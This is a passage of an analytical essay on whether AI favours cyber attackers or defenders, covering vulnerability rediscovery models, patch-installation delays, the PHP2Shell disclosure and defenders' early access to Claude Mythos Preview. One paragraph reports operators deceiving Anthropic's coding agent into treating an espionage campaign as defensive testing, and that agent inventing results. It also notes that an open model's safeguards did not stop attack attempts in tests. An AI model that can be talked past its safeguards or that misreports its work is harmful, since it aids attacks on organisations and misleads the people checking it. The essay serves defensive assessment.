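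In a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla had inferred a low chance of rediscovery from the large number of bugs in software, without allowing for how people discover vulnerabilities. This is a good objection, because two people who use the same methods may keep finding the same few flaws among thousands. In another mailing-list exchange that year, a critic said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough.

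Later evidence hasn't settled the question. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a 2017 RAND Corporation study the most sophisticated analysis up to then, and say it supports Rescorla but isn't conclusive. That study predates today's AI tools, which may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do. Too few AI-found bugs in OpenSSH have been rediscovered to estimate a rediscovery rate.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that highly optimized tools may make the two sides' discoveries more correlated, which they find would favor the defender. If both sides used the same model in the same way, the overlap might be very large, but it probably wouldn't be complete. Finding the old OpenBSD bug took many runs of the same model, so two people who each ran it only a few times could easily get different results. An attacker can also use a different model, or give the same one different instructions.

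### New code, harder flaws and diminishing returns

The zero-day model also assumes that no new flaws appear. Suppose instead that a program gains ten new flaws a month, and that attackers and defenders each have a 5% chance per month of finding any given flaw. The number of flaws that neither side has found settles at about 100, and each side is the first to find about five a month. Defenders take an average of 20 months to find each of the attackers' zero-days, so attackers have about 100 at any one time.

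Now suppose AI doubles both rates of discovery. At first each side is the first to find ten flaws a month, because there are still 100 undiscovered flaws. As that stock falls to 50, the rate drops back to five, but by then attackers have been first to about 25 more flaws than they otherwise would have been. Defenders, however, now take only ten months on average to find a zero-day that attackers hold, so the number attackers have at any one time falls from 100 toward 50. An equal boost therefore gives attackers more new zero-days for a while but fewer usable ones in the long run.

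This improvement depends on new flaws appearing at the same rate. If AI also leads people to write twice as much equally flawed code, attackers will permanently be the first to find ten flaws a month, and their stock of zero-days will return to 100.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a related result about attacks on AI systems. If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders are certain to close all of them eventually, as long as every open attack keeps some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates don't undo the repairs. If the number keeps growing, closing each attack eventually doesn't guarantee that all of them are closed at any one time. In the program with ten new flaws a month, for example, defenders eventually find every flaw, but there are always others they haven't found.

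Garfinkel and Dafoe report that neither diminishing returns nor correlated discoveries challenge the basic mechanism, but diminishing returns do move the turning point. Suppose each unit of effort is a random look at the software that may turn up a flaw the searcher already knows. A defender who spends D units then misses a share e^(−D/N) of the flaws. If both sides start with equal effort, doubling both efforts helps the defender only above 38% coverage, up from 33% without diminishing returns. If the attacker's effort is so small that it hardly ever finds the same flaw twice, that threshold rises to 50%. The defender also never quite reaches full coverage, because going from 90% to 99% takes as much effort as getting to 90%.

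More capable models may also increase N, the number of flaws that anyone can find. Earlier searchers, for example, may have been unable to find the OpenBSD bug. Suppose N is 10 and each side finds eight flaws, which gives the attacker 1.6 zero-days. A new model then raises N to 40, and each side finds 16. The defender has found twice as many flaws, but its coverage has fallen from 80% to 40% and the attacker has 9.6 zero-days. So a defender who was past the turning point with last year's tools may not have reached it with this year's.

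### Models that include patching

Defenders have to patch flaws as well as find them. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) models open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. In this model, defenders have a fixed patching capacity, but the rate of exploitation rises with the number of open flaws.

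In Yun and colleagues' main example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5, a defense rate of 50%. The exploitation rate is 0.005 times the arrival rate times the number of open flaws. These values produce 2.06 successful exploits per unit of time. With an AI factor of 4, exploits rise fourfold to 8.24 when both sides have AI. When only attackers have it, exploits rise to 13.23, or 6.4 times the starting figure.

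The result for two-sided AI is weaker evidence against symmetric crediting than it sounds, because the factor of 4 also applies to the arrival of new flaws, which rises from five to 20. Every process then runs four times as fast, so attackers exploit about 41% of new flaws both before and after. More exploits per year is still bad for the victims, but attackers gain no advantage in the model apart from the assumption that AI brings four times as many new flaws. The paper's introduction says exploits can rise more than proportionally even under symmetric scaling, but here they rise exactly in proportion, from 2.06 to 8.24 per year.

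The absolute figures also look too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must end in exploits or the queue will grow forever. The same calculation gives about 10 exploits with AI on both sides and 17.5 with AI for attackers alone, so the three cases stay in the same order.

If new flaws stayed at five while patching and exploitation both quadrupled, defenders could patch ten flaws in the time it takes five to arrive, and under the model's rules exploits would fall to roughly 0.1 per unit of time. An equal boost could therefore quadruple exploits or nearly eliminate them, depending on how AI affects the supply of new flaws.

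In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) hold the supply of new flaws fixed and still find that an equal doubling for both sides can be disastrous. In their model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at a rate of 0.4, and exploits the flaw and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover each flaw at a rate of 0.25. They patch at a rate of 1, but flaws arrive at a rate of 0.8, which leaves an effective patching rate of 0.2. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' growth rate, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times before defenders patch it.

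AI then doubles attackers' power to attract other attackers, along with defenders' rates of discovery and patching. Effective patching improves sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2, because all the extra capacity goes toward the backlog. But discovery only rises to 0.5, while the number of attackers now grows at a rate of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Because attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times, but the average has no bound because a few go undiscovered for a very long time while attackers keep multiplying.

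With other values in the same formula, an equal boost of 25% lowers the average from 34 exploits to about 18. A boost of 50% brings it back to about 34, and a boost of 67% or more makes it infinite. A small boost therefore helps the defender and a large one helps the attacker, which is the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern.

The result also depends heavily on one assumption. Cosandal and colleagues keep the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves at 0.25, so doubling the rate of attraction more than triples the growth rate of attackers. If AI also doubled the rate of exploiting and leaving, the number of attackers would grow at a rate of 0.3, and the average would fall to about 6.6 exploits. In reality, the number of attackers can't grow without limit. Cosandal and colleagues have a second model in which interest in a flaw fades, but they ran the AI comparison only on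 the first. The more robust lesson is that a bottleneck in one step can waste improvements in another. In their example, most of the improvement in patching is wasted because discovery can't keep up, so a test that measured only patching would greatly overstate the defender's gain.

### Finding which side of the turning point a system is on

An assessor can tell whether an equal boost would help or hurt mainly from what share of the attackers' flaws defenders have already found. Attackers don't publish their lists, but two teams of defenders can stand in for the two sides. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The first team has found a fifth of the flaws on the second team's list. If its 200 flaws are also a fifth of all the flaws, the total is about 1,000. Together the teams have found 320, or 32%, so an equal doubling would be close to neutral.

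This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the overlap will make coverage look higher than it is. Some overlap may be realistic when predicting zero-days, though, because real attackers and defenders may also share tools. The best test would make the two teams differ about as much as a real attacker and defender do.

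The pace of discovery is another clue to coverage. If a defender repeats a search with the same tool and effort and keeps finding as many new flaws as before, coverage is probably still low. If the number drops sharply, the defender may be close to finding all the flaws that tool can find. The defender would have to restart the count with each more capable model, and count flaws in new code separately from those in old code.

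It is harder to measure how quickly flaws appear and how long they last. Yun and colleagues fitted their queueing model to records of 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects, covering December 2016 to May 2024. Very long patching times were much more common than in simple queueing models. This hurts defenders in a model like Cosandal and colleagues', where a few long-lived flaws account for most of the damage. The records show when each flaw was discovered and patched. An assessor would also need to know when the flaw entered the code, to estimate how long defenders take to discover it, and when users installed the fix.

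Contests between AI agents, like those in *Cybersecurity AI*, could test the turning point directly. Both sides work on the same targets at the same time, so the results reflect the difficulty of each role rather than how fast organizations deploy their tools. A single contest gives only one point on the curve. Repeating it on the same targets with increasingly capable models, always giving both sides the same one, would show whether attackers' success rises or falls as both improve.

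## The delay between a fix and its installation

Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until people install the fix, and in the meantime attackers may learn about the flaw from the defenders' work. A tool that doubles the number of flaws defenders find therefore improves security only as machines receive the fixes, and it can make some systems less safe until they do.

### From discovery to installation

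Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, write a fix and agree on a publication date. Until that date, everyone involved is supposed to keep quiet, an arrangement called an embargo. Publishing the fix lets users know they should update, but it also lets attackers compare the old code with the new.

In October 2026 this process broke down for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, and that the flaws could let an outsider take over a server. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says researchers had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026,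 researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits using AI tools and their own expertise. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz later found the flaws independently.

The flaws stayed secret for most of the next eleven weeks. Fastly, which filters traffic for websites, gives a timeline of the last day in *PHP2Shell*. On the afternoon of October 20, the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online without technical details, and the PHP project moved its release forward a day. That evening Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. About eight hours later, Fastly saw the first tool named after the flaws. A supplier of ready-made software then released packages containing the fix more than six hours before the official release. By the time of that release, at 14:00 UTC on October 21, more than 100 internet addresses had used such tools.

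Some attackers may have known even earlier. Amazon found an attempt dated October 17 on one of its decoy systems, but doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. After the release, Cloudflare, another company that filters web traffic, counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and millions later. But many such requests are harmless, and about a third of those that Fastly stored were labeled by their senders as defensive checks.

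AI makes leaks like these more dangerous, because an attacker may need only a hint to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who comments that this speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes. One developer's experience doesn't show how often a hint is enough. But if it often is, every additional person who hears about a flaw adds more risk than before, and even an unusually urgent update notice gives attackers a hint.

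### When publishing a fix adds risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers would eventually find a certain flaw on their own and use it while every system was open. Suppose also that if defenders publish a fix, there is a 20% chance that attackers will turn it into an exploit. If half of all systems have the fix by then, the expected share of systems open to attack is 10%, the same as if defenders had never found the flaw. If hardly any systems have the fix, the expected share is nearly 20%, so the defenders' discovery has almost doubled the expected harm.

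But if attackers had a 50% chance of finding the flaw anyway, publishing is better even if nobody patches in time. PHP2Shell gives some support to this higher figure, since OpenAI and Wiz found the flaws within months of Calif, but one case is weak evidence of how often separate groups find the same flaws.

### A model of exposure

Suppose the unpatched share of systems halves every h days after a fix comes out, and a working exploit arrives after t days. The share still exposed when the exploit arrives is

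E = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 30 days, 50% of systems are still unpatched when an exploit arrives on day 30, compared with 98% when it arrives on day 1. Many systems stay unpatched after the exploit arrives, so it is also useful to add up the exposure over all the following days. For an exploit that arrives on day t, this total is (h/ln 2) × 2^(−t/h) days per system.

| Exploit arrives after | Unpatched share halves every | Share exposed on arrival | Total exposure (days per system) |
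|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 21.6 |
| 15 days | 30 days | 71% | 30.6 |
| 1 day | 30 days | 98% | 42.3 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 25% | 5.4 |
| 15 days | 15 days | 50% | 10.8 |

Halving both times leaves the exposed share at 50% and halves total exposure. Any equal speedup also reduces total exposure and leaves the share unchanged, since E depends only on the ratio of t to h. So in this model, equal speedups never hurt defenders, and the damage comes from attackers speeding up while installation stays slow.

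Whether defenders gain from an equal speedup depends on the kind of attack. If attackers can break into every exposed system within hours, the harm depends on the share of systems still exposed when the attack arrives, and defenders only break even. If attackers must work through victims one at a time, the total time that systems stay exposed matters more, and defenders come out ahead.

Attackers sometimes have an exploit before a fix exists. If they have it a week before the fix and h is 30, total exposure is about 50 days per system, with seven days before the fix and 43 after it. Halving h reduces the total to about 29 days, so faster installation still helps a good deal against a zero-day.

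Now add a share L of systems that nobody ever patches:

E = L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

With L at 9% and both times at 30 days, 54.5% of systems are exposed when the exploit arrives. Over the first year, exposure averages about 50 days per system, 30 of which come from the unpatchable systems. Halving both times now reduces the total by only 17%, to about 41 days, because faster installation doesn't help the unpatchable systems and a faster exploit exposes them slightly sooner.

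### How quickly organizations patch

The largest recent study is Verizon's annual report on data breaches, published in May 2026 with data from 2025. It focuses on the list of exploited flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. The news site CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43.

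Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, gave Verizon more than a billion anonymized records covering four years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts instances, meaning one flaw on one system. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon.

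Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, which seems to conflict with Verizon's 43. The two figures probably measure different things. A company with a thousand affected machines might fix a typical machine in nine days but take 43 to reach the last one. The time to fix the last machine matters to an attacker who needs only one, while a criminal trying to infect as many as possible cares more about how quickly the typical machine is fixed.

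The Qualys figures are detailed enough to estimate h. Organizations had already patched about 12% of instances before CISA listed the flaw, leaving 88% open. If 9% never close and 35% remain open after 28 days, the number of open instances that will eventually be patched halves about every 17.5 days. The model then predicts that 69% are open after a week, which fits well with the 60% to 70% that CISO Platform, a site for security executives, reports from the same survival analysis. This h is probably too low for organizations in general, because Qualys's customers pay to have their systems scanned and a CISA listing publicly marks a flaw as urgent.

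Defenders worked harder in 2025 than in 2024 but did worse because they had more to fix. The number of instances in the Qualys data rose by 78% in a year. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security update covered a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July. AI that finds more flaws can therefore lengthen h if the people who install fixes don't also get help.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

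The best-known figure on attackers' speed comes from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which examined the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication in the standard public catalog to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

This sounds like the one-sided acceleration that the model warns about, but the detailed counts tell a milder story. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks the totals down by delay:

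| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 days after publication | 38% | 39% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share exploited within a month hardly changed, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were years old. Most patching happens in the first weeks, so a shift from three years to six months makes little difference to E.

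Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit, as measured by Google, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes the negative number to mean that exploitation routinely begins before there is a patch, but an average alone can't show that. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it, the average is about −7 days, even though the patch came first for nine of the ten flaws.

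Google and VulnCheck also count from different points, Google from the patch and VulnCheck from the flaw's publication. They probably see different attackers too. The metrics in Google Cloud (2026) come from its Mandiant unit's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. VulnCheck collects reports from many sources, and a third of the flaws on its list for early 2026 were in systems for managing websites. Google's figure is therefore more useful for assessing the threat from spies, and VulnCheck's for assessing mass attacks on small websites.

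The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. But VulnCheck's count of flaws of every severity exploited within 31 days has stayed close to 200 per half-year since 2024. Attackers may have moved toward more serious flaws, or the two companies may collect evidence differently.

None of this shows how much AI has contributed. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models. In 31% of the breaches it studied, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that exploitation was a more common starting point than stolen passwords. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers attribute this more to organizations falling further behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI, though they expect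 new models to make the problem worse.

### Hospitals, factories and abandoned software

An average h obscures the systems that are patched very differently. A hospital's scanner or infusion pump often runs software that only the manufacturer can safely change, and the hospital can't easily take the device out of use. Industrial control systems, which operate machinery in factories, power stations and water plants, may have to keep running until a planned shutdown. A faulty update to one of these systems could stop production or injure someone, so caution is often reasonable.

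Suppose every plant of a certain kind installs updates only at its annual shutdown, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year. The plants then install a new fix six months after its release on average, however quickly the manufacturer wrote it. An exploit that appears 30 days after the release can still affect 92% of the plants, and one that appears after a day can affect nearly all of them. Faster exploit development therefore makes little difference to these plants, because most would be exposed for months anyway. Finding flaws faster doesn't help them much either, unless it leads the manufacturer to ship better software in the first place.

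Abandoned software may not get a fix at all. PHP2Shell affects versions of PHP going back to 5.4, but the PHP project released fixes only for version 8.2 and later. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists corrected source code for versions 7.4 to 8.1, which someone still has to build and install. Anyone running a version older than 7.4 has to upgrade, which can break a website written for the old version. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers run outdated versions.

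Other owners don't know they have the software. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that the control panels of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls run on PHP. Attackers used PHP2Shell and a second flaw to take full control of 24 of these firewalls in four countries. An administrator who had updated every website could still have missed the firewall protecting those sites.

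Some of the 9% in the Qualys data may be equipment like this, and some may be ordinary computers that were forgotten. An assessment needs to treat the two differently, because AI could help an organization find a forgotten computer but can't get approval for an update from a manufacturer that no longer exists.

### Few flaws are ever exploited

One reply is that slow patching matters less than it seems, because attackers never exploit most flaws. Garrity finds that in the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was only 1.4% of the number published. Compared with the previous six months, published flaws rose by 45% and newly exploited ones by 10%. Of the 1,061 flaws that he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

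This is good evidence that most of the new discoveries haven't yet led to attacks. It is weaker evidence about the future, because many of the AI-found flaws are recent and exploitation often comes months or years after publication. The count of 14 includes only flaws that AI helped to find, so it would exclude a flaw that a person found in 2019 and an attacker later used AI to exploit.

If organizations could tell in advance which flaws attackers would use, they could fix those first and leave the rest. A June directive from CISA (2026) takes a similar approach, requiring federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and letting them defer others. The criteria include evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and whether the system is exposed to the internet. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets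 all four criteria. At the pace in the Qualys data, about 79% of instances would still be unfixed by then.

Setting priorities doesn't remove the delay, though. The Verizon and Qualys figures already cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and more than a third of instances were still open after four weeks. AI may also change which flaws should be fixed first. The Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that one of the PHP flaws had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one."

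### Automatic updates and other protection

Automatic updates can make h very short. If the unpatched share halves every two days, an exploit that arrives after a week can still hit 9% of systems, compared with 85% when h is 30 days. Browsers and phones often update this way, and a company that hosts thousands of websites can update them all together. But even when h is two days, an exploit that arrives after one day can hit 71% of systems. A vendor can shorten h further by sending the update to everyone at once, but a faulty update then breaks everyone's system at once.

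Defenders can also protect a system before they patch it. Cloudflare deployed firewall rules against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the official disclosure, including for customers who pay nothing. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. The computers' design also helped. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security, who says most of the public exploits don't work reliably on real systems because a standard protection moves a program to a different place in memory each time it runs.

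The early results were much better than one would expect from the model's 98%. Two weeks after the release, Hacktron found widespread attempts but far fewer confirmed break-ins. Attack code built for one target seldom worked on the next, so most systems did not yet face an exploit in the model's sense. Counting t from the first public attack code would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

These protections have gaps. A firewall rule works only for traffic that passes through the firewall, and Fastly notes that PHP2Shell has no fixed text for a filter to match. The delay in adapting the exploit may not last. In Hacktron's tests, frontier AI models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models tested failed. Hacktron expects the gap between them to shrink.

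### AI that tests and installs fixes

AI could also shorten h directly. Much of the delay comes from checking whether an update will break something, and an AI agent could install the update on a copy of the system, run the organization's programs and report what fails. Abbasi argues that only automation can close the gap, not more staff, tools or process improvements. His employer, Qualys, sells products for this purpose, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

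His own figures give more reason for hope about ordinary patching. Over four years the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, while the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million, so the share still open fell from 45% to 35%. The number closed within 28 days rose about ninefold. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, and 2025 was worse than 2024. Still, organizations handled far more fixes than before, mostly without the AI agents that are now available.

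Automation helps most where checking is the main cause of delay. It should help a lot at a company that delays updates because two engineers have to test 600 of them, but only a little at a power station that can't restart its controllers until spring. In both cases, an assessor would want to see h fall in organizations that had adopted the tools, without a rise in updates that caused failures, because evidence that AI writes correct fixes doesn't show that they are installed sooner.

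### Turning latency into a discount

The model gives a way to convert these delays into a discount on measured defensive uplift. The share of systems protected when an exploit arrives is

(1 − L) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

An assessor can average this over the times at which exploits arrive, using VulnCheck's counts for early 2026 as a rough set. This excludes the 116 flaws first exploited before or at publication, because defenders were probably too late to earn credit for finding most of them. Of the remaining 379, attackers first exploited 75 within a month, another 156 within a year and 148 later. The assessor can assume typical delays of 16, 200 and 1,000 days for the three groups. For patching, Qualys estimates 9% for L and 17.5 days for h, and counting from publication, as these estimates do, is generous.

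On average, 81% of systems then have the fix when the first attack comes, so the delay alone would reduce one unit of defensive uplift to 0.81. If AI lets attackers exploit every flaw in a tenth of the time, the figure falls to 0.56, but it returns to 0.81 if installation also becomes ten times faster. If every exploit arrives one day after publication and installation does not speed up, the figure falls to 0.04.

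The true effect of faster exploits may be smaller. Some exploits took a long time to appear because nobody wanted them sooner, and AI won't necessarily change that. The calculation also covers only the first attack, but a system patched on day 20 is still safe from an attack on day 21. If firewalls and similar measures block half the attacks on unpatched systems, the figure also rises, from 0.04 to 0.52.

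A single discount for all software would be misleading. An assessor should estimate separate discounts for browsers, company servers and industrial equipment, and weight each by the harm that attacks on those systems could do. If the estimate of harm from offensive uplift already includes faster exploits, the discount on defense should use the old value of t to avoid counting them twice.

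## How fast attackers and defenders adopt AI

Attackers and defenders may not start using an AI model at the same time. A defender who gets uplift from a model six months before attackers have it will avert much more harm than one who gets the same measured uplift six months after.

### Why defenders may adopt later

Mistakes usually cost defenders more than attackers. Take an AI system that cuts a computer off from the network when it suspects an intrusion. If the suspicion is right, acting saves an amount B. If it is wrong, acting costs an amount C in lost work. Acting pays on average only if the probability p that the suspicion is right meets the condition

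p > C/(B + C)

If an intrusion would cost £1 million and a needless disconnection costs £50,000, the system is worth using once about 5% of the intrusions it flags are real. On a production line where a needless stop costs £4 million, more than 80% have to be real. The factory may therefore wait years for a tool that an office can use today.

Attackers can start using AI much sooner than defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a full AI-run attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. An attacker who expects £100,000 from a success makes a profit if one attempt in 1,500 works, and can discard the failed attempts. CNAS adds that attackers who don't mind collateral damage have less to lose when an AI system misbehaves.

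Defenders also need time to find out how reliable a tool is. The National Academies point out that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about its behavior, and that even experts can't always predict what it will do. A bank that has tested one version of a model may have to test the next one too. Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy among the advantages of offense. A better model doesn't shorten the time a hospital may need to invite bids, check whether privacy law lets it send its records to an outside company, and get approval for any software that touches medical equipment.

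The delay should be shorter for tasks where an AI's mistakes do less harm. An AI tool that wrongly reports a flaw in source code wastes a reviewer's time, but it doesn't stop a service. Defenders can therefore use AI to search code well before they trust it to disconnect machines or change settings by itself. So good test results for finding flaws are weak evidence that defenders will soon use AI to respond to attacks.

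### What slows attackers

Attackers may lack access to the best models, and the companies that provide models can monitor how customers use them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built software around Anthropic's coding agent and deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing. They gave the model an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and broke into a small number of their targets. But the model sometimes invented results, so people had to check its reports. Using a commercial service also exposed the operators to detection.

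An attacker can avoid that monitoring with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced one called Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in tests by British and American government institutes. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes expensive hardware. A small criminal group may have to rent that hardware from someone who can see what the group is doing.

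Skill also still matters. The NCSC found in March 2026 that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost nothing 18 months earlier. No model finished it. They did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

Finally, attackers can go to prison. Lohn counts their illegitimacy among defenders' advantages. A criminal group can't openly hire staff or ask a supplier for technical support. But Lohn notes that many criminals work from countries that protect them from their foreign victims. The risk of arrest hardly affects government hackers, who also have the money and skill to run a large model themselves. So these obstacles delay AI adoption most for small criminal groups and least for government hackers.

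### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Surveys report high AI adoption among defenders. The World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026) says 77% of organizations already use AI in their cyber operations. That figure combines very different uses, since a company with an AI email filter and a company whose AI agents shut down servers can both be counted. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (2026) also cautions that the pace and depth of adoption vary considerably.

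Some evidence suggests that AI tools help defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Such organizations probably also have larger and better security teams, so the tools may account for only part of the savings. Google's AI agent Big Sleep is a more direct example. It has been finding flaws in real software since late 2024, and in July 2025 it found a serious one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

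Attackers don't answer surveys, so their adoption of AI becomes known only when someone catches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools in their operations. According to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026), Google's threat intelligence team later found a zero-day exploit that it believes was the first developed with AI. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* adds that attackers had used the exploit.

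These records can't show which side adopted AI faster overall. They do show that the most capable defenders weren't late, since Google's Big Sleep was finding real flaws months before the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected. Most organizations, however, are less capable defenders than Google. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An organization that has put off basic maintenance is also unlikely to have adopted AI defenses early.

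### Project Glasswing and its comparison groups

In 2026 one group of defenders got a powerful model before attackers did. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations. IBM announced that it had joined on May 19, and on June 2 the program expanded to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's terms always excluded companies under Chinese or Russian control. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software also did not get access.

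Mosk counted the software flaws that the twelve partners and IBM each published every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared the growth with that of 267 Chinese firms. He also compared it with that of 26 large firms from outside China, but only up to May 2026, because some of them may have joined in the June expansion. A third comparison added Russian firms to the Chinese ones, which made no difference because the Russian firms had published only ten flaws in total. The table gives the main estimates, converted into percentages.

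| Comparison | Months after the launch | Increase in published flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | April to September 2026 | about 120% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for changes from February | April to September 2026 | about 63% |
| Large firms outside China | April and May 2026 | about 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretended launch a year earlier | April to September 2025 | none |

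The first row is the main result, which amounts to about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of the usual 29. The last row is a check on whether the two groups were already diverging, and it gives some reassurance that they weren't.

The second row matters because Chinese firms couldn't use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, publicly released in February 2026. When Mosk allows for a separate change starting that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview falls by about half. This adjustment probably removes too much, because it also absorbs gains from March, when the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview. The true figure may lie between 63% and 120%.

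The 40% estimate is statistically weaker, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the others. Measured against Chinese firms, the increase was also modest at first, roughly 27% above the February level in the first month of access and 68% in the second. It grew further after the comparison with the 26 firms had ended.

At least one of those 26 firms also seems to have had the model. Mosk's list includes Cloudflare, and TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that Cloudflare found about 2,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious. Including a firm with access in the comparison group makes the effect look smaller than it is. Cloudflare also published no flaws in April and May. A company can usually fix flaws in its own online services without listing them in a public catalog, so counts of published flaws can miss a large part of what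 defenders find.

Anthropic's partners are among the world's largest software producers and have large security teams, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary company would do with the same model. The Chinese firms are much smaller. The 27 that Mosk names each published about five flaws a month before the launch, and restricting the comparison to them lowers the estimate to about 90%. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, the American firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this, and the number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month.

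The excluded firms could still use Chinese AI models. The study therefore estimates the uplift from Mythos Preview over weaker AI tools, which is less than the full uplift over having no AI.

### What the firms found and fixed

The extra flaws included high-impact ones, which can do more damage than the median flaw. These rose by about 150%, or 23 more per firm each month. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that crash a program. The firms were probably not just clearing a backlog, because the median time between reserving a catalog number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

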